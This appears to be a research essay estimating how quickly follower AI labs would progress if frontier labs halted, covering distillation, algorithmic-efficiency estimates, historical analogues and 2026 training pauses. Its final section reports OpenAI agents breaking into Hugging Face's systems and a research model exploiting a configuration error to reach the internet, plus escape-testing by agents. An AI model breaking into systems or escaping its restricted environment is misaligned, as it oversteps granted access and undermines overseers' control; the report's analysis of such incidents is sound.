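The result is sensitive to the compute ratio, for which published figures range from 5 to 16. It also depends on the true gap. ChinaTalk would add two months to Epoch AI's figure because the American companies wait longer to release their best models. The last two columns below show how many months remain for drafting to explain.

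| Leaders' compute advantage | Lag from compute alone | Left to explain if the true gap is 7 months | Left to explain if it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.8 months | 0.8 | none |
| 10 times | 11.1 months | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 16 times | 13.4 months | 6.4 | 4.4 |

If the leaders have a fivefold advantage in compute, the followers are about as close behind as one would expect from their chips. The case for a large effect from distillation therefore depends on the higher ratios. Those are more plausible for 2026, because China's share of the world's compute has been shrinking, but the fivefold figure may be more accurate for the earlier years covered by the seven-month average.

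The formula underestimated the lag of one American follower, Meta. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.75 times as much compute as Meta's lab, which by the formula should have put Meta less than three months behind. In May 2026 Meta's best model was almost eight months behind, even though Meta had hired people from the leaders and could learn from their products like anyone else. Meta's lab was less than a year old, which may explain the difference. But because the formula was off by five months for Meta, it can't establish that distillation is worth 6.5 months for another follower.

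Other estimates are similar. According to Hindustan Times, researchers put the Chinese lag at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that it could almost double without distillation. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes the steadiness of the lag as a sign of copying, since distilling each American model and releasing an imitation would always take a few months. This inference is weak because the formula also gives a constant lag without any distillation, provided the leaders' advantage in chips stays the same and everyone's methods improve together.

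Since a constant lag means equal speed, this estimate implies that ending distillation would set Chinese developers back 6.5 months once and leave their pace unchanged. That would count against the argument from concentration, but the calculation assumes that followers get the leaders' methods without having to find them. If a follower's methods were six months out of date, its lag would be about 2.7 months longer. If it had to find all of its methods itself and did so more slowly than the leaders, it would fall further behind every year. Thirteen months is therefore too low an estimate of the gap if followers gained nothing from the leaders, and it doesn't apply if the leaders have stopped producing new methods. How quickly followers could produce their own methods depends on what they can discover with less compute.

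### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training results, and he doubts its effect can easily be expressed as a number of months. Using another model's answers takes research, because training on them sometimes makes the student model worse. The best models also now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a developer needs its own environments, software and chips. Based on their published work, he thinks the Chinese labs are excellent at this.

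DeepSeek showed that a developer can do without a teacher. In its work on R1, it also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to start from. This method was less efficient and the results were rougher, but the model learned to reason. Developers without a teacher could also pay people to write the solutions, as the American companies do. According to Interconnected, China could build a data industry quickly if its labs needed one, and losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for a few labs.

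The blog's argument relies partly on Anthropic having accused only independent start-ups. It suggests that labs inside large companies have their own data and need distillation less. Anthropic's September figures undercut this, since the largest user by far was Alibaba. Lambert's article dates from February, when the known quantities were less than a tenth as large. In Interconnects' later article *The distillation panic*, he still defends distillation in general, but says that stopping companies from extracting more than the services are meant to provide is important for the American lead.

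Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps the Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so closely. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. A several-fold saving in compute gains a company months, but the companies that achieve it also have capable researchers and run many experiments of their own.

ByteDance may provide a cleaner test of how much distillation matters. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI lab to distil other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he also argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of its Chinese rivals, distillation probably matters less than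 the Institute for Progress believes.

Zhang's argument is easy to overstate, because a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But Anthropic could combine distillation with everything else it knew. A follower that relies on distillation because it can't teach a model some skill itself is less able to surpass the teacher.

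### Ideas that move from followers to leaders

Leaders also copy from followers. DeepSeek developed *multi-head latent attention*, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and compares several answers to the same question. Fortune (2025) quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who found that American companies had discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations independently but that others were "genuinely new". Because many Chinese developers publish their methods and release their models' parameters, the leaders can easily adopt such ideas.

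Leaders contribute more to this exchange than followers do. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how language models improve with compute, and ChinaTalk judges that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. But some of the leaders' current speed comes from followers' research, and a halt would not stop that research or keep followers from copying each other. Moonshot, for example, could still read DeepSeek's papers, download its models and train on their answers.

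## Whether research with less compute can advance the frontier alone

Once followers have matched the leaders' last models, how fast they advance depends on their own research, which they must do with far fewer chips. Better methods can make up for some of that shortage. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but Epoch AI notes that it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

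This kind of progress is usually called *algorithmic efficiency*, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If it improves fourfold, reaching the same capability takes a quarter of the training compute.

### Catching up and going further

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "algorithmic progress". *Catch-up progress* is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. *Frontier progress* is how far improved methods raise the highest capability that anyone can reach. Followers need only catch-up progress until they match the halted leaders, and frontier progress after that.

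Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure from models' release dates, scores and estimated training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing something nobody can observe, such as how well the methods of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2026. The two rates can also differ. A developer can use distillation to reproduce an existing capability with little compute, but Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't by itself produce a higher one.

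### The estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, tries to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. It assumes that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. The study estimates $k$ by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share their methods and data. The average estimate is 0.168. With $k$ fixed at this value, the study calculates $b$ for other models and finds that, excluding distilled models, it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

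This estimate relies on only twelve Llama models, and its results differ across the three generations. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold improvement. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

MIRI's estimate covers only catch-up. MIRI took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, identified the models that reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the scores, and 16-fold at the median. Two of Alibaba's models show a similar improvement. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold improvement in a year.

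The results for individual scores range from twofold a year to 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that the method was unreliable and probably overstated progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the estimate ignores. But he agreed that threefold, the best-known earlier figure, was too low for catch-up progress. His own forecast for the following year implied almost 13-fold progress. MIRI's author expected 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure was between 2 and 200.

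The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training. Other estimates near it may agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that efficiency doubles every six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. One measures the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

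### A follower with a tenth of the compute

If a follower has methods as good as the leaders' but a tenth of the compute they had when they stopped, it reaches their level when efficiency has improved tenfold. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, this takes $12 \times \ln 10 / \ln g$ months.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Time to reach the leaders' level |
|---|---|---|---|
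| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, without distillation | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 months |

This example assumes the follower's number of chips stays constant. If the follower doubled its chips every year while efficiency tripled every year, it would need 15 months rather than 25.

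In practice, other companies have beaten the leaders' records after a median of just under six months. Some of those companies had much more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, and all were adding chips, but the short waits still suggest that catch-up is faster than threefold a year. The higher rates also apply at this stage of a halt because the followers could still distil the leaders' last models.

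After that, the estimate that leaves out distilled models is the better guide. *A Rosetta Stone* finds that with training compute fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units for the actual frontier. On the ECI's scale, that is about 7 points a year rather than 13. So a follower that drew level and then kept its training compute fixed would have an independent pace of a little over half the frontier's, provided methods kept improving at the old rate. If efficiency improved threefold a year rather than sixfold, the pace would drop to about a third of the frontier's. The study's range for fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, implies a pace anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the frontier's.

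But the leaders produced many of those improvements. Economists' models of AI research often assume that efficiency depends on all the research done so far. In the simplest version, doubling that total doubles efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total and efficiency both triple each year, and that followers do a quarter of the new work. If the leaders stop, both grow only 1.5-fold in the following year. The loss would be smaller if the leaders had been keeping their results secret or repeating each other's experiments.

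### Whether the best methods need large scale

A follower might also gain less from a good method than a leader would, because some methods work better the more compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods after failing to account for the progress others had measured. Ho's 2024 study implies that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten in total, and published estimates for those they couldn't test added less than another factor of ten.

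They then trained models of several sizes with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute of a large 2023 training run gives a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds a further factor of 3.7 at that scale.

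Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that large developers gained much more from algorithmic progress than small ones, and that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and use of new methods.

The difference matters less for a company close behind the leaders than for a university. In these figures, the Transformer's advantage grows from a factor of about 8 to about 352 as compute rises ten-million-fold, or roughly 1.7 times for each tenfold increase. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would therefore still get nearly 60% of the gain. This calculation is rough because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the trend has to hold over about five more factors of ten.

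*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar experiments on a reduced version of GPT-2. Together, three improvements that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, made no difference to training the small model but has become important in large ones. Josephson thinks most of the biggest advances also matter mainly at large scale, and can be worth a factor of 10 to 50 to a developer with enough compute.

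Josephson's own example, DeepSeek, shows that a follower can find and use methods that work best at scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1. According to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most were of this kind. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can often use smaller experiments to predict how a method will work in a large model. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That would shut out most universities but hardly any of the followers discussed so far.

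Developers may also have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to keep scaling up, a possibility that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises. If so, followers whose compute had stopped growing would look for different methods, and past experience would be a poor guide to how many they might find.

Data may matter more than any of these methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. This is encouraging for followers, who can download the same datasets and test ways of filtering them on small models. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models can learn from huge amounts of mediocre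 text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not capture.

### Where the major methods came from

Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which have also had more compute than almost anyone else. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that companies with less compute are unlikely to innovate faster, even if some of the ideas didn't need much compute. The best example of such an idea is the Transformer, which Google's researchers developed in 2017 on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

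Many later methods also took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s. The method that needed the most compute, training models to predict several tokens at once, took $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that in eleven days. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, this would cost about $1.2 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

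Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods, and universities developed the other 7. The university methods include FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the Transformer, and AdamW, a widely used training procedure. Six methods came from China, five of them from DeepSeek, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

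This conclusion is too strong for the frontier. The catalogue counts only published experiments, so it omits failures and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The catalogue also omits the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all work after pre-training. The compute used to develop a new method has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 the typical one could require around a thousand H100s. Most followers could still obtain that many, but few universities could.

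A shortage of compute may make companies behind the frontier more inventive. They have more reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, while a leader loses more money if such an idea ruins a huge training run. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention seems to be an example. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most past gains to data, but lists multi-head latent attention among several signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more.

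Progress does not always require a larger pre-training run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from later training. GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI. A follower that could not do a larger pre-training run might improve in the same way, but it would still need a lot of compute, because OpenAI was rapidly scaling up its reinforcement learning.

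Followers have therefore shown that they can make existing kinds of model much more efficient. They have not yet introduced anything as important as reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to a roughly tenfold saving in compute on some tests. If the leaders stopped, steady improvement would probably continue more slowly, and large advances could take much longer. There are too few examples to estimate that delay well.

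### Using AI to do the research

AI systems could do some of the research that the leaders would stop doing during a halt. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI was speeding up the leading companies' research noticeably but not dramatically, and expected the effect to grow over the next few years. The speedup would normally widen the leaders' advantage, because they have the best models and the most chips to run them on. A halt would change that, at least if the leaders kept selling access to their models. Followers could then use the best models for their own research, and the leaders would no longer have better ones in-house.

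Renting also lets a follower use the leader's chips. If a halt led OpenAI to move compute from research to serving customers, and some of those customers were rival developers, part of that compute would still speed up AI research. OpenAI could refuse to serve those rivals, much as Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a follower has already downloaded. By most estimates, open-weight models were three to seven months behind the frontier in autumn 2026, so followers without access to Claude or ChatGPT would have research assistants about as good as those the leaders had earlier that year. But followers would have to run these assistants on their own chips, which would leave fewer chips for experiments.

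Agents can write code and propose ideas quickly, but somebody still has to train models to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithm quality yields little until the developer has more chips. Epoch AI's Anson Ho also expects compute to be a serious bottleneck, though he sees roughly a 15% chance that automated research will improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year.

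This bottleneck may be less severe for work on data. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different versions of a dataset and comparing the results. Chinese start-ups that struggle to buy good data would have a particular reason to try this approach.

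## What happened when leaders were stopped in other fields

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have never all stopped training at once, so nobody has seen how fast the followers would advance without them. But other fields have lost their leaders, and economists have measured what the remaining researchers did. World War I cut American scientists off from German journals starting in 1914, and hundreds of eminent life scientists have since died in mid-career. Governments have also restricted funding for stem-cell research and made a telephone monopoly share its patents.

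These events are useful evidence because the researchers they affected did not choose them. Scientists who work with a star may be productive because the star helps them, or because stars pick productive partners. A star's sudden death lets economists separate these explanations by comparing the change in output among the star's partners with the change among similar scientists whose partners lived. In an invented example, if the first group goes from 10 papers a year to 6 and the second from 10 to 8, the estimated effect is a loss of 2 papers a year, a quarter of the 8 that the first group would otherwise have written. This method doesn't count anything that slows both groups equally, so it can miss part of a slowdown that affects a whole field.

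### American scientists without German research

German scientists received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the war cut them off from scientists in the Allied countries. Before the war, one German chemistry journal normally reached Harvard's library 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans and Austrians out of most international conferences, a boycott they formally ended only in 1926.

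References to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to references to research from home. Scientists cited enemy papers from before the war as often as they had before, so the fall was probably due to their not having seen the new work rather than to a refusal to cite it.

Some fields had more to lose than others. The table shows where the most influential research cited by two groups of American scientists came from before the war.

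| Origin of the research | Cited by US biochemists | Cited by US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy countries, mainly Germany | 32% | 6% |
| Other Allied countries, mainly Britain | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers in leading journals than they would have if they had relied on German research as little as biologists did. For Italian physicists, who relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, the estimated loss was 55% compared with a field that used only domestic research. These figures come from the yearly output of 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930. The affected fields had not recovered by 1930.

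In this case the German biochemists correspond to the halted leaders and the American biochemists to the followers, who kept the leaders' old work but lost prompt access to the new. The match is incomplete because German scientists kept working. The study therefore measures only what the followers lost by not seeing new research, whereas in a halt the field would also lose the research itself.

This result does not establish that followers in AI would have an independent pace of two-thirds. American biochemists still had American research, and the German journals eventually arrived, so a complete loss might have slowed them more. The average output of all the scientists also fell during the war and the boycott, and the comparison removes whatever part of that fall the fields shared. On the other hand, the war might have disrupted the fields that relied on Germany in ways unrelated to journals.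 Iaria and colleagues checked several such possibilities and found that the result holds without the chemists, who did much of the weapons research, and after adjusting for each country's war deaths. Scientists in the affected fields were also no more likely to die during the war.

Scientists lost the most output when they were cut off from the very best research. Those who had relied on the top 1% of papers, ranked by how often later researchers cited them, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Major discoveries also declined. In fields that depended on enemy research, a scientist's chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination had been about one in a thousand each year, and the estimated decline was about as large as that original chance. This estimate is much less certain than the one for ordinary papers because so few scientists ever write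 such a paper. If AI research behaves similarly, followers on their own would lose more of the rare large advances than of the routine improvements.

Scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, partly because a scientist who rarely publishes has few papers to lose. This gives some reason to think that the leaders' absence would noticeably affect even the most capable followers.

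### Collaborators after a star's death

A single scientist's death leaves the rest of the field intact, unlike a war, which disrupts far more than research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

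The working-paper version of *Superstar Extinction* (2008) studied stars who died at an average age of 57 and had written papers with an average of 47 other medical-school faculty members. It matched each of these coauthors with a scientist who had worked with a star who lived. The two had to be at similar career stages, and their output had to have followed similar paths up to the date of the death.

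The collaborators' output seems to have declined because they lost a source of ideas. The decline was sharper for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's own, and for coauthors of the most cited stars. Coauthors of well-connected stars did not suffer the most, as they should have if the stars had mainly helped them to get grants. The output of the closest and most recent collaborators fell only slightly more than that of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. It should have fallen much more if the coauthors had mainly lost a partner with skills they lacked.

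The dead star corresponds to a halted leader, and the coauthors to followers that learn from it. The parallel is weak in one respect, because most followers in AI do not write papers with OpenAI or Google. But the coauthors' losses depended more on how close their ideas were to the star's than on physical or social closeness. If a leader in San Francisco were halted, a developer in Beijing pursuing the same line of research could therefore lose as much as one nearby.

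The decline is much smaller than the one among American biochemists, which is unsurprising because a coauthor lost one person and could still read everything the rest of the field published. In a halt, followers would lose new work from several leaders at once, which is closer to what happened in 1914.

### Newcomers after a star's death

A decade later, two of the three economists and a new coauthor looked at everyone else in the star's field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died before the end of their careers. The economists used software that groups papers by topic to find the research closest to each star's recent papers. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, with an average of 76 papers each at the time of the death. They compared these with about 31,000 subfields built the same way around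 the papers of stars who lived.

Papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7%, while papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. The increase was largest among the most influential papers, at about 38% for those that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine. Most of the growth came from scientists with little or no previous work in the subfield. They took up the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and the growth was strongest in papers that did not cite the star.

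Here the halted leader is again the star, but two groups correspond to followers. Those who had worked with the star slowed down, while outsiders moved into the field. The outsiders' entry seems to support the view that followers would simply replace the leaders in AI, but the study contains two important qualifications.

The first is that the newcomers' total output did not change. They wrote more in the star's subfield and correspondingly less elsewhere, so biomedical research as a whole did not speed up. Something similar could happen in AI if a company moved its researchers and chips from robotics or video generation to frontier language models. That would help keep the frontier advancing but slow the other work.

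The count of papers also leaves out those the star wrote. Output from everyone else rose by about 5%, an estimate that is itself quite uncertain. Whether this makes up for the star's absence depends on how much of the work the star did. If the leaders produce a share $s$ of a field's output and then stop, the others must increase their own output by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

to keep the total unchanged. An increase of 5% is enough to replace a leader who did one-twentieth of the work. If the leaders did half of it, the others would have to double their output. Nobody knows what share of useful AI research the leading companies do, but it is certainly much larger than one-twentieth.

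Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field. The stars rarely controlled access directly. Only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. After the death of a star with above-average citations, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13%, compared with less than 4% after the death of a less cited star. The increase was also largest where the star's work had been losing momentum.

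In some subfields, the star's former coauthors seem to have kept newcomers out. Entry was weaker where they sat on grant panels, received much of the subfield's funding or formed a close-knit group. These differences all point the same way, but many are small enough to be due to chance.

### Leaders that worked under restrictions

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. American laboratories could still use private money for other lines, and laboratories abroad could continue their work. Using research in other countries for comparison, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* that American output in the field was 35% to 40% lower than it would have been without the restriction. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years, after which leading American universities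 and American researchers with foreign partners drove a recovery.

The American laboratories correspond to the halted leaders, and the foreign ones to the followers. Of the five studies, this one has the most familiar political setting, a rule that binds one country while others carry on. But the percentage measures the change in the leaders' output, so it is little help in estimating the effect on the followers or the world's total. The study is more useful for understanding how leaders get around a restriction. An AI company under a halt might similarly look for a foreign partner, although a ban on training would be harder to avoid than a limit on one source of money.

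In 1956, the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents to other American companies without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. It found a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but no effect within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out of the market.

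Bell is comparable to the leader, and the companies that used its patents are comparable to the followers, but Bell never had to stop its research. The decree shows what can happen when followers gain knowledge, which a halt alone would not give them. A halt at OpenAI or Anthropic would resemble the decree only if the company also published its methods or if employees took them to other companies.

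The First World War produced a similar result. Germany's rivals lost from missing its new research but gained from the right to use its old inventions. Iaria and colleagues cite Moser and Voena (2012), who found that when the United States opened German patents to American companies after the war, this increased patenting by American inventors, but not until the 1930s.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

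The studies are more consistent than they seem. Researchers who had relied on a leader's new work slowed down when they stopped receiving it. Newcomers did well when they could understand what the leader had done, could afford to enter, and had been holding back because of the leader. The table compares three of the events with a halt by the leading AI companies.

| | War and boycott | Death of a star | Bell decree | Halt in AI |
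|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new work | Reaches others late | Ends | Continues | Stops at the frontier |
| Leader's past work | In print | In print | Free to use | Models on sale, many methods secret |
| Leader's position afterwards | Returns after years | Never returns | Never leaves | Can return when the halt ends |

The American biochemists fell behind even though they could read every German paper from before 1914. AI followers would have the leaders' last models, which are better than old papers, but they would know less about how the leaders got their results. A biologist who moved into a star scientist's subfield after the star died could learn from the star's papers how the experiments worked, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret.

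American biologists did much better than biochemists because the biologists and their Allied colleagues already produced most of the leading research they needed. Perhaps the most useful question to take from the war is whether AI followers are more like the biologists or the biochemists. Chinese developers are a little like the biologists because they have made innovations of their own. But most major advances have come from the leaders, so the followers look more like the biochemists, though they could become more like the biologists if they had to.

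Newcomers in biomedicine could enter cheaply because most were established scientists who already had a laboratory and a salary and only had to change topic. A newcomer to frontier AI needs at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The outsiders who brought new ideas into the stars' subfields resemble university researchers and small start-ups, which can't afford a frontier training run. Meta, SpaceXAI and the large Chinese companies can afford one, but they already compete with the leaders, and in biomedicine the stars' existing competitors contributed little to the growth.

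Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for access to it probably favour insiders, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. They separately examined subfields with many clinical trials, which were the closest match in their data to research that needs costly infrastructure. The effects there were similar in size, but those subfields made up only a tenth of the sample, too few for a firm result. Clinical trials also don't need anything as scarce as a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. If halted companies kept their chips for serving customers, they would hold back newcomers much as a star scientist's coauthors did when they controlled the grants.

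The leaders in AI don't seem to scare others away, either. ChatGPT's success drew DeepSeek into language models, and investors have since put money into dozens of companies doing much the same. The leaders also weren't losing momentum in 2026, unlike many of the stars whose absence was followed by the largest surges. So a halt would remove an example to follow more than an obstacle. Researchers with quite different approaches to AI may be exceptions, since they struggle for funding while language models improve so fast. Some of them might get their chance during a halt, and the biomedical results suggest that such outsiders can produce unusually influential work.

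Followers would also have to consider that the leaders might come back, which nobody who entered a dead scientist's subfield had to worry about. A company that spends billions to overtake OpenAI during a halt could fall behind again soon after the halt ends, since OpenAI would still have its staff, its customers and perhaps more chips than before. The shorter followers expect the halt to be, the less reason they have to make that investment.

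Finally, the losses came faster than the gains. The output of scientists who had relied on enemy research dropped sharply once the war began. The newcomers' contribution after a star scientist's death grew gradually and made up for the coauthors' losses by about the fifth year. AI companies work faster than biomedical laboratories, and new entrants have built competitive models in ten months to three years. Even so, in a halt of about a year, the followers would probably feel the loss of the leaders' new work before newcomers had contributed much.

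## What the AI pauses and restrictions of 2026 show

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training for anywhere from 11 days to six weeks or more. Meanwhile, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and the leading companies made their models harder to distil. The pauses are small examples of a leader stopping, while the restrictions are closer to the reverse, where the leaders continue and the followers lose some of what they get from the leaders.

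### What stopped and what rivals released

The first pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

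In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days and also covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

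Anthropic's latest stop is longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is too slow.

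| When | What stopped | For how long | What went on | Other companies' releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September | Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1 still came out on 1 September | The same two, then GPT-6 Astra |
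| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Security tests with agents | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2, three more Gemini 4 models |
| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next generation | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments; Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November | Gemini 4 Neon; GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November |

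The other companies that released models in August were followers. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, August 2026), and DeepSeek unveiled a test model (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8*, August 2026). Neither model set an ECI record. In September, the new models came from other leaders. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

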